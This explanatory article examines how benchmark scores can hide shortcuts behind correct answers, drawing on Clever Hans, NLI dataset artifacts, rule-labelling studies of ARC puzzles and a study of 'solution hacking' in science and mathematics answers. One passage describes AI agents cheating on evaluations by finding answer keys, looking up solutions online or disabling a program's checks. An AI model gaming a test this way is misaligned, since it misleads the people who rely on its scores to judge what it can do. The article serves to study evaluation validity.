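# Reporting AI benchmark scores when models mix shortcuts with intended solution methods

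## How can one benchmark score hide two ways of solving the problems?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare them. Each problem, called an item, has a reference answer. A grader, often a short program, checks the model's final answer against the reference answer, and the share of items on which the two agree is the model's output accuracy. When a company announces that its model scores 70% on a science test, that 70% is nearly always output accuracy, which doesn't take into account how the model reached each answer.

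Readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of an ability broader than the test itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the researcher picks a task that uses it, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, writes 1,000 such problems and counts the right answers. The count only measures how the model did on those 1,000 problems, so the researcher has to infer from it whether the model can do mathematics.

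NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, points out that one accuracy figure can be used to describe either how well a model does on a fixed set of items or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The second use needs a wider margin of error because the items are then only a sample. Both uses concern how often the model's answers are correct, so even a very precise estimate doesn't show how the model reached them.

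Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a model scores on a test, from competence, which is the general ability the test is supposed to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that most AI studies report performance and assume it is a good stand-in for competence. This assumption can mislead in two ways. A model may have the ability but fail the test because of some incidental demand of the task, or it may score well without using the ability. The second possibility matters most when interpreting a high score. An intended method is any way of solving an item that uses the ability its writer set out to test, while a shortcut reaches the answer without using that ability. Output accuracy counts correct answers from both together.

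### Five ways to be right without the expected solution

People use "shortcut" loosely for several different things, and an invented test question helps distinguish them. The question is meant to test reasoning about overlapping sets: "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" The choices are 40, 44, 47, 50 and 53. The intended solution adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 6 numbers counted twice to get 47.

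Another solver might notice that the pattern repeats every 15 numbers with 7 hits each time, count 42 hits up to 90, and then add 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 to get 47 as well. This is a valid alternative method, and it counts as intended because it exercises the ability being tested, even if the item's writer never thought of it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended methods for each item as the set of strategies that experts in the field would accept, including the reference solution. Under its definitions, whether a technique is a shortcut also depends on its role in the solution. Trying out candidate answers is fine where that is an accepted method and the solver covers every possibility, but it is a shortcut where the item calls for a derivation and the solver stops at the first candidate that happens to fit.

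Suppose the writer usually creates wrong choices by slightly raising and lowering the right one, so that the right answer tends to be the middle value. A model that picks the middle value gets 47 without using multiples. This shortcut will keep working on other items by the same writer.

A model that picks at random will also choose 47 one time in five. Because such a guess uses no clue, the model will probably choose a different answer if it gets the same item again. The distinction between guesses and shortcuts is a little unclear in practice. Ren and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a model proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, and checks only that it fits the given conditions. Guesses of that kind do much better than chance.

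The model may also have seen the exact item and its answer in its training data, which evaluators call contamination. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a milder form, in which the training data contained many problems of the same kind but not this one. They suggest that someone who has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while someone who has seen 10,000 can solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. Strictly speaking, a remembered answer is also a shortcut, since it bypasses the ability being tested, but it is kept separate because the remedy is different. A model can't recall the answer to a newly written item, whereas the middle-value habit persists in every new item from the same writer.

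Last, an AI agent (a model that can run programs, open files and browse the web) might find the answer key on the machine where the test runs. A rule-breaking shortcut is one that the task forbids or that exploits a fault in the test or its grader. Official definitions put the weight in different places. The UK's AI Security Institute, in the wording that Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) reproduces, counts an action as cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and serves to reach a goal by a route the task should not permit. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ask instead whether the model exploited a gap between what the task should measure and how someone implemented it, in a way that spoils the measurement. Read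 literally, the second definition would take in the middle-value trick as well. Their examples are narrower than that, though: agents that search the web for solutions, disable the checks in a program, or crash a server they were supposed to break into. (They call the first of these "solution contamination", which is a different thing from contamination of the training data. The model looks the answer up during the test.)

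People disagree about whether using an unintended method that nobody forbade makes an answer faulty. The arithmetic of scores is the same either way.

### Earlier cases, from a horse to neural networks

Shortcuts misled examiners before computers existed. In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission investigated and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which the commission had not done, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). Shown number cards, the horse tapped correctly 98% of the time when the questioner could see the card and 8% of the time when nobody could. For sums, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total, and Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When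 the experimenters knew the totals, he got 29 out of 31. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Without realising it, the questioners were giving him the answer by bending forward slightly when the tapping was due to start and jerking their heads up slightly when it reached the right number.

Hans had a nearly perfect score under ordinary conditions, and a thousand more trials under those conditions would have confirmed it. Removing the cue while keeping the sums the same revealed the shortcut.

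Language researchers found the same problem in the late 2010s. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who read a first sentence and wrote second sentences to match each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentence alone, although the task as described is impossible without the first. The classifier got 67% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where always choosing the most common label would have given about 35%. It could do this because the workers' writing habits gave clues to the label. For contradictions, they often used "nobody" or "no", or mentioned a cat, apparently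 because so many of the original photo captions were about dogs.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a shortcut that uses both sentences. A model might predict that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. That works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which agreed with this family of shortcuts and half of which did not, and tried four models that did well on the standard MultiNLI test. The models were almost always right where the shortcut gave the right label. Where it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261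 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases like these under the name "shortcut learning" and explains why ordinary testing misses them. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new test pictures from the same source, so the test score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the shapes are moved around, the network drops to random guessing, because it had learned to sort by position.

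Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A rule that bypasses the ability being tested usually fits this definition, but it can still work on altered items if they happen to keep the clue it relies on. Failure on altered items is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, while success on them is weaker evidence that there was none.

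The middle-value trick has a real precedent from the same period. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) describes RAVEN, a set of picture puzzles modelled on an IQ test. RAVEN's makers created each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer, so a solver could find that answer by picking the most common value of each attribute among the choices, without looking at the puzzle. Networks that saw only the answer choices could score above 90%.

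The models discussed above are old, but similar clues still appear in newer datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that in inference datasets written by language models, the second sentence alone gives away many of the labels, much as it did in datasets written by crowd workers.

### The arithmetic of a mixed score

Suppose two models take the same benchmark. Model A uses the intended method on every item and gets 70% of them right. Model B uses a shortcut on half of the items, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and the intended method on the other half, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Write s for the share of items on which a model uses the shortcut, a(shortcut) for its accuracy on those items, and a(intended) for its accuracy on the rest. Then

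accuracy = s × a(shortcut) + (1 − s) × a(intended)

B scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as A. If someone rewrites the items so that the shortcut works only 10% of the time, without making them harder for the intended method, A still scores 0.70 but B drops to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

B used the shortcut on half of the items, but got 45 of its 70 points, or 64% of its right answers, from it. The shortcut's share of right answers is larger than its share of items whenever the shortcut is more accurate than the intended method.

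The score alone cannot settle either question, because the formula has three unknowns and the score is one number. Two more invented models, C and D, make the same 70%:

| Model | Share of items with shortcut | Accuracy with shortcut | Accuracy with intended method | Score | Score when the shortcut works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 65% | 70% | 54% |
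| B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 75% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Adding more items of the same kind would not help. It would fix the 70% more and more exactly for all four.

The size of the fall, however, can be used to estimate s. It equals s times the drop in the shortcut's accuracy, so dividing B's loss of 40 points by a drop of 80 points gives s = 0.5. This assumes that B keeps using the shortcut after it stops working. If B switched to the intended method on those items and got 50% of them right, it would score 50% overall, and the same division would give s = 0.25. That 50% is also an assumption, because B's accuracy with the intended method is known only for the items where it originally used that method, and the others might be harder or easier.

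Gururangan and colleagues split the test items of SNLI, a language-inference dataset, into Easy items, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. One of the leading models of the day scored 84.7% overall, but 92.4% on the Easy items and 69.4% on the Hard ones. About two thirds of the items were Easy, so the overall score is the weighted average, 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 ≈ 85.

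That sum doesn't establish that s = 0.67, because the split records only where a clue was available. The model may have solved many of the Easy items by comparing the two sentences as intended. The Hard items may also contain clues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue. Finding s requires establishing which method the model used on each item, since it may not use the same one throughout.

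## What did researchers find when they read the rules behind correct answers to visual puzzles?

The most direct way to find out which method a model used is to ask it. Beger and colleagues gave three AI models visual puzzles and told them to return the rule they had found along with each solution. They then read several thousand of these rules and judged whether each used the idea the puzzle's designers intended. The study first came out in October 2025, and the team has since revised and retitled it.

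### The puzzles

The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as what counts as an object, small quantities and simple geometry. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a semi-private set of 100 ARC puzzles, and 88% with more computation. The best program in that year's ARC competition scored about 54% on a different hidden set. Chollet called o3's result a breakthrough, and AI companies now routinely quote ARC scores when releasing models.

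A single ARC puzzle can combine several ideas, which makes it hard to say what a solver has understood. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore built a simpler set around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". They made ten puzzles by hand for each concept and gave each puzzle three test grids, for a total of 480 test grids, which Beger and colleagues count as separate items. They reasoned that someone who has the concept "inside" should be able to use it in ten quite different puzzles. With three tries per test grid, people averaged between 83% and 97% depending on the concept, while GPT-4, a leading model at the time, got between 3% and 33%.

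### What the models and the people had to do

Beger and colleagues tested three 2025 models, o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two versions of the test. In the text version, each grid was a block of digits from 0 to 9, which is how nearly everyone presents ARC puzzles to models. Each digit stood for a colour, and the pairing was arbitrary, with 1 for blue and 4 for yellow, for example. In the image version, the models got pictures of the grids. The researchers also varied whether a model could write and run Python code and, for o3, how much it reasoned before answering. Each model had one attempt at each item, and an output grid counted as correct only if every cell matched and the format was the one requested.

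Beger and colleagues compared the models with people using unpublished records from the 2023 study. For that study, Moskvichev and colleagues had recruited 482 people online and dropped 67 who seemed inattentive or gave empty explanations. The rest built their answers in a visual editor and had to describe the solution in words whenever they solved a puzzle. Beger and colleagues used only people's first attempts because the models had a single attempt.

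The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits all the demonstrations and uses the concept that the designers meant. A correct-unintended rule also fits all the demonstrations, but through some other pattern. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration. One team member labelled each rule against the designers' own version and another reviewed the label. (Pairs of labellers working separately agreed on about 85% of a sample, and the models' grids followed their stated rules in over 90% of cases.)

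These labels depend only on the demonstrations, so they may not match the score. A correct-unintended rule may give the wrong output on the test grid, and a rule that fails on the demonstrations may happen to give the right one.

### One puzzle and its rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each demonstration shows a grid of several coloured objects, then the same grid without the highest and lowest objects. One person's rule was to keep the grid the same size and "simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude, working from digits, gave nearly the same rule, which was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. Both rules count as correct-intended.

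Gemini's rule for the same puzzle was to list the connected shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by the digit that encodes the colour, and remove the first two. The rule fits every demonstration because the top and bottom objects happen to come first in that order. Its label is correct-unintended. Nothing in the puzzle requires the top and bottom objects to be small, and if the middle object of three were the smallest, the rule would remove it and keep either the top or the bottom one. The rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

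o3's rule was to find the smallest size among the objects and delete every object of that size. It didn't account for all the demonstrations, so the researchers labelled it incorrect.

A model can answer a puzzle correctly with a bad rule. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an earlier study of o3 alone by Beger, Fu and colleagues, describes a top-and-bottom puzzle that o3 got right with a rule that deletes every region touching the edge of the grid. The rule fails on two of the demonstrations but worked on the test grid, so the answer counted as correct.

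The models also failed on different puzzles. In another puzzle, where the answer is a single cell with the colour in the middle of the input, o3 found the intended rule. Claude's rule was to take the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which fitted the demonstrations and gave the right output.

### Text: high scores, fewer intended rules

o3 got 75.6% of the grids right with digits as input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, slightly more than people's 73%. Without Python it got 77.1%. The table shows how Beger and colleagues labeled the rules, but only for the correct grids.

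| Solver | Correct grids | Correct-intended rule | Correct-unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect. The share was also roughly 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. o3's share was similar across all four combinations of reasoning effort and Python access, ranging from 27% to 33%.

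The human figure is uncertain because, for nearly 19% of correct grids, people gave no rule or one that was off the point or too vague to label. Leaving those grids out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If people had used an unintended or incorrect rule for all of them, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's and higher than Claude's. That is unlikely, because a person who writes a lazy description may well have solved the puzzle in the intended way. Still, the true gap could be much smaller than the one between 7% and 27%.

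The people also saw coloured pictures, while the models got digits. People given blocks of digits might notice patterns in the digits too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that the difference doesn't affect their main point, because others had taken high scores on this same digit format as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions. I think the reply works against that inference, but the difference in format still weakens the comparison with people.

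 A closer match is available in the image version, where o3 and the people worked from the same kind of input. There, 30% of o3's 140 correct grids had unintended or incorrect rules, so the digits can't be the whole explanation. (Some of those rules may really be misreadings of the picture, which can look like shortcuts.)

The rules behind wrong grids are more useful for understanding how shortcuts affect a score. In the text version, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a correct-unintended rule. Across right and wrong grids, o3 stated a correct-intended rule on about 275 items and got 96% of them right. It stated a correct-unintended rule on about 137 items and got 55% right. Even incorrect rules led to a correct grid about a third of the time. o3 did better with the intended method than with shortcuts, unlike Model B in the earlier invented example. Its correct-unintended rules covered 29%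 of the items and produced 21% of the correct grids. Part of the difference may come from the items themselves, if o3 tended to fall back on unintended rules when the puzzle was hard.

No such breakdown exists for people, because participants in the 2023 study were asked to describe their rule only after they had solved a puzzle correctly. Some people who got a grid wrong had probably found the intended rule but made a mistake filling in the cells.

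### Images: the opposite result

Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given pictures. Without Python, none of the three got more than 7% of the grids right. With Python, o3 got 29.2% right, apparently because it could use image-processing software to read the grid, but Python barely helped Claude (6.9%) or Gemini (5.8%). More reasoning without Python didn't improve o3's accuracy.

Beger and colleagues found that all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, so these low scores understate how well the models could find the rules in pictures. The next table counts correct-intended rules over all 480 items, whether the grid was right or wrong. The image figures come directly from the study, and the text figures are calculated from its percentages for right and wrong grids.

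| Model and input | Correct grids | Correct-intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The gaps in the image version are too large to attribute to chance. The gap is 17.7 percentage points for Gemini (95% confidence interval 14.0 to 21.4) and 10.8 points for o3 (6.2 to 15.5). In about four in five cases where Gemini gave the intended rule, its grid was wrong.

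Many of the errors came from misreading or misdrawing the grid. The models often got its dimensions wrong, put an object a cell or two out of place, or matched a colour to the wrong digit. A single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect, even if the model's rule is right. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of o3's classifiable image answers and 77% of Gemini's.

In the text rows, Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often, although o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher, a lead of 99 grids. Roughly half of that lead came from o3 carrying out the intended rule more reliably, and the rest came from unintended and incorrect rules that happened to work. So the claim that text scores overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts holds for o3 and Gemini, but by this count it doesn't hold for Claude, whose accuracy nearly matched how often it stated the intended rule.

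Some of Claude's errors were also trivial formatting mistakes. Without Python, its text accuracy was 60.2% under the strict format rule, but 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids with extra brackets or different separators between rows. Accepting these formats did not change o3's accuracy at that setting.

### What the shortcuts looked like

The oddest rules relied on the digits that encode colours. In an "above and below" puzzle, a few cells of one colour lay out of place relative to another colour, and the solver had to recolour cells accordingly. o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger digit, which happened to be the out-of-place colour in both demonstrations. Swapping the two colours would break this rule, though a person would hardly notice the change. Beger and colleagues found such rules especially often where the solver had to choose a colour by its position. In a small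 follow-up, a later OpenAI model scored lower when they replaced the digits with symbols.

Other rules replaced a concept with a measurable property that correlated with it. In one puzzle, shapes overlap and the task is to identify the one at the bottom. Claude's rule was to pick the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This makes some sense, because the shapes on top hide part of the one underneath. The rule fits the demonstrations and would give the right answer on all three test grids, so scoring the outputs on that puzzle would not expose it. It would fail on a grid where a thin ring lies on top of a solid square, because the ring has the lower density.

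Several rules worked cell by cell where a person would talk about objects. For a puzzle about removing stray cells from a picture, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours. For one about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area that reached the border of the grid. Gemini's rule is closer to the intended idea, since having an open path to the border is close to what "outside" means, while majority voting blurs real edges and only sometimes gives the right picture. A labeller has to decide whether a rule rewords the intended concept or uses a different one, and reasonable people could disagree about some of these rules.

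Some rules were very long. To extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 gave a five-step procedure that removed the background from each row, found the shortest stretch that repeated, trimmed the rows to match and then did the same from top to bottom. The procedure worked on the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues suspect that models arrive at such rules after simpler patterns have failed.

In the weakest cases, there was hardly a rule. For a puzzle about completing shapes, o3 tied each output to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration, effectively listing separate cases. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical, the demonstrations left only two plausible answers, a line along the top or a line down the right side, and o3 chose between them by whether the line's colour already appeared in the grid. Such a rule will be right about half the time, and with so few test grids, its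 correct answers are hard to distinguish from those based on understanding.

The vocabulary of the rules supports the same conclusion. The researchers counted how many rules behind correct grids contained words for objects, such as "shape", "line" or "square", and how many contained words for the grid, such as "cell", "row" or "value". People used object words much more often than the models did, and grid words much less often. The team calls this analysis preliminary because they chose the word lists by hand. Some of the difference must also come from the input, since a solver that receives rows of digits has good reason to write "row" and "value".

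### Newer models

Accuracy on these puzzles has risen since. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the original 480 items in text form. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 86.7%, well above o3's score and above people's first-try accuracy. But the puzzles have been public since 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.5% on these, although the researchers judged them no harder than the originals.

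Each new puzzle has ten test grids, which makes it harder to pass with a rule that works by luck. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The model may have used rules that fit only some of the grids, or it may have used the intended rule and occasionally gotten a cell or two wrong. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which.

Mondorf and colleagues studied the numbers inside the model after it had processed the demonstrations, rather than labelling the models' stated rules. They tested whether puzzles of the same kind produced similar internal states. Puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar states than puzzles that didn't in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. At the same point in the model, the figure for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept was 64.5%. This suggests that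 the model picks up something more general than the individual grid, though not mainly the concepts people used to organise the test. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to produce its answers.

The closest follow-up on the leading commercial models is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), by members of the original team. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on 400 public puzzles from the original ARC. The three American models got between 84% and 89% of the output grids right, even at mostly low reasoning settings. Instead of reading the models' rules, the researchers then gave each model five further tests on each puzzle. The model had to write its rule as a Python program, sort examples into those that follow the rule and those that don't, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and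 work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Across the five models, only 21% to 58% of attempts at a puzzle passed all five tests. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that passed each test 80% of the time, with independent results, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models passed all five more often than the same calculation predicts from their own pass rates. The new tests also changed the ranking. Kimi had the lowest output accuracy, at 63%, but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax, whose output accuracy was 73%.

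The Python test is the closest thing here to a rule label. The researchers ran each program on about 300 further examples of the puzzle, so a rule that depends on a coincidence in three demonstrations will almost certainly fail. A strange rule that always works will pass, so in that respect the test is more lenient than a human reader looking for the intended concept. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote by hand, the models' programs passed 6% to 25% of the time.

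Models often produced the right rule but gave answers that didn't follow it, much as in the image version of the earlier study. When a model had written a correct program for one of the public puzzles but got another of the tests wrong, the wrong answer matched its program only 21% of the time.

No published study seems to have repeated the hand-labelling of stated rules on models as recent as these. *Reasoning Like Humans*, a 2026 conference paper that proposes a new kind of model for ARC, comes closest. Its abstract reports that in preliminary ConceptARC tests, current high-performing models were much less reliable at reasoning with the concepts than at solving the tasks, but gives no figures. The 27% for o3 therefore shouldn't be applied to newer models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings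 about some reasoning tasks may not hold for the latest systems.

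## How often do correct answers to hard science and mathematics questions skip the reasoning?

Models usually write out a solution to a science or mathematics question before they give the answer. A reader can check whether that solution derives the answer, even though there is no intended rule to compare it with, as there is for a visual puzzle. Ren and colleagues had AI judges do this for eleven models in August 2026. The judges found a shortcut behind roughly one in five correct answers to competition-level and harder questions.

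### What counts as a shortcut in a written solution

Ren and colleagues call it "solution hacking" when a right answer depends on a shortcut at an essential step. They ask three questions about a suspicious solution. Does the shortcut replace the step the item is meant to test, or only an incidental value along the way? Does it avoid the tested ability, or use it in a way the item's writer didn't expect? Does the reasoning establish the answer by itself, or only show that a candidate answer fits some of the given facts?

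Two chemistry solutions from the study identify a salt by trying candidates, but Ren and colleagues accept only the first. In that one, the model turned the data into an equation with one unknown, tried iron, checked every stated fact, and used the same equation to exclude the other metals. In the second, the salt was 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. It never worked out the figures for the nitrate (77%) or the carbonate (87%), which would have ruled them out. The answer was right, but thallium hydrogen phosphate is also 81% thallium and would have passed the same check.

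Other techniques can also be legitimate or shortcuts, depending on how they are used. A solver may cite a standard theorem, but not the formula the item asks it to derive. Computing a number is fine as a check on a derived result, but it is a shortcut if it replaces the derivation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) similarly classifies the same wrong detail in a reference as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it points to another one.

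Ren and colleagues sorted the shortcuts into five kinds and a remainder. The table gives each kind's share of 682 flagged solutions, by subject.

| Kind | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
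| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | Asserts the key result, or solves a simpler problem instead | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough, since AI judges are better at noticing a shortcut than at naming its kind.

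A typical case of formula guessing comes from a physics question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The intended solution derives the shape from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the curve is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In a mathematics question about the longest closed tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle, a model presented a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. Some guesses are explicit, as when one model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" and then tried a candidate.

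### Flagged solutions and credited answers

The main part of the study covers 3,528 solutions, or about 320 per model, to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention shortcuts. Three AI models then judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer. (Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because, on a sample labelled by experts, the judges missed more shortcuts than they wrongly flagged, though this might not hold where shortcuts are rarer.)

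The judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of solution hacking requires a right one, so they measure how often models take shortcuts, not how much of a score depends on them. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because the two harder groups include weak older models and the easy group doesn't. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

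Difficulty doesn't fully explain how often correct answers skip the reasoning. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study but had the lowest rate, 16%, while the mathematics part of HLE had 42%. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they haven't tested this separately.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides better evidence about answer formats. It compares models on identical problems, either with four answer choices or with the model writing code to compute the answer. Answer choices inflated accuracy, even after a correction for lucky guesses and with computed answers allowed to be off by 20%. The correction turns a raw accuracy p into (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), so 70% becomes 60%. The study's audit also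 found faulty reference answers in 19 of the 67 problem templates. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for computed answers, but by only 2 to 6 for multiple-choice answers. When given choices, models had apparently often picked the faulty reference answer, which is hard to reach by calculating.

Measuring how shortcuts affect a score requires looking only at correct answers. Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy as the share of all items that a model answers correctly without being flagged by the judges. GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% of items correctly, and the judges flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its derivation-adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%.

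| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% (1) | 21.0% | 38.0% (3) |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% (2) | 11.0% | 41.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% (3) | 23.9% | 34.8% (5) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% (4) | 17.8% | 37.5% (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% (5) | 8.2% | 40.4% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% (6) | 21.2% | 33.1% (6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% (7) | 19.5% | 30.1% (7) |
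| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% (8) | 23.7% | 26.0% (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% (9) | 19.0% | 15.8% (9) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% (10) | 28.8% | 11.0% (10) |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% (11) | 44.1% | 5.7% (11) |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls to third after the adjustment, while Kimi-K3 takes the lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. Ranks change only among the top five models, whose accuracies are within about 4 points of each other. With about 320 items per model, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the original order was already uncertain, and the adjusted order is not much more certain.

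Gemini's rise is also open to doubt because its solutions were harder to flag than those of most models. The three judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and to keep the judging fair, none could judge its own solutions. Flagging a solution from one of these models therefore required both remaining judges to agree, while other models' solutions needed only two of three. Gemini would fall behind GPT-5.5 if 14% of its correct answers were flagged instead of 8.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hard to place at all because it produced no response on 22.7% of the items.

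A numeric answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference, so 981 would pass where the answer was 979. This tolerance makes sense for a physical measurement, but in a counting problem it gives credit for a wrong answer.

GPT-4.1's 44.1% is the highest share in the table, but it amounts to only 4.4 points of accuracy because the model got so few answers right. GPT-5.5 lost 10.1 points. The judges flagged 60% of all GPT-4.1's solutions, and only about 7% of those had the right answer. They flagged 22% of GPT-5.5's solutions, and about 46% of those were right, nearly the same as the 49% for its other solutions. So weak models take shortcuts more often but gain less from them, as Ren and colleagues also note.

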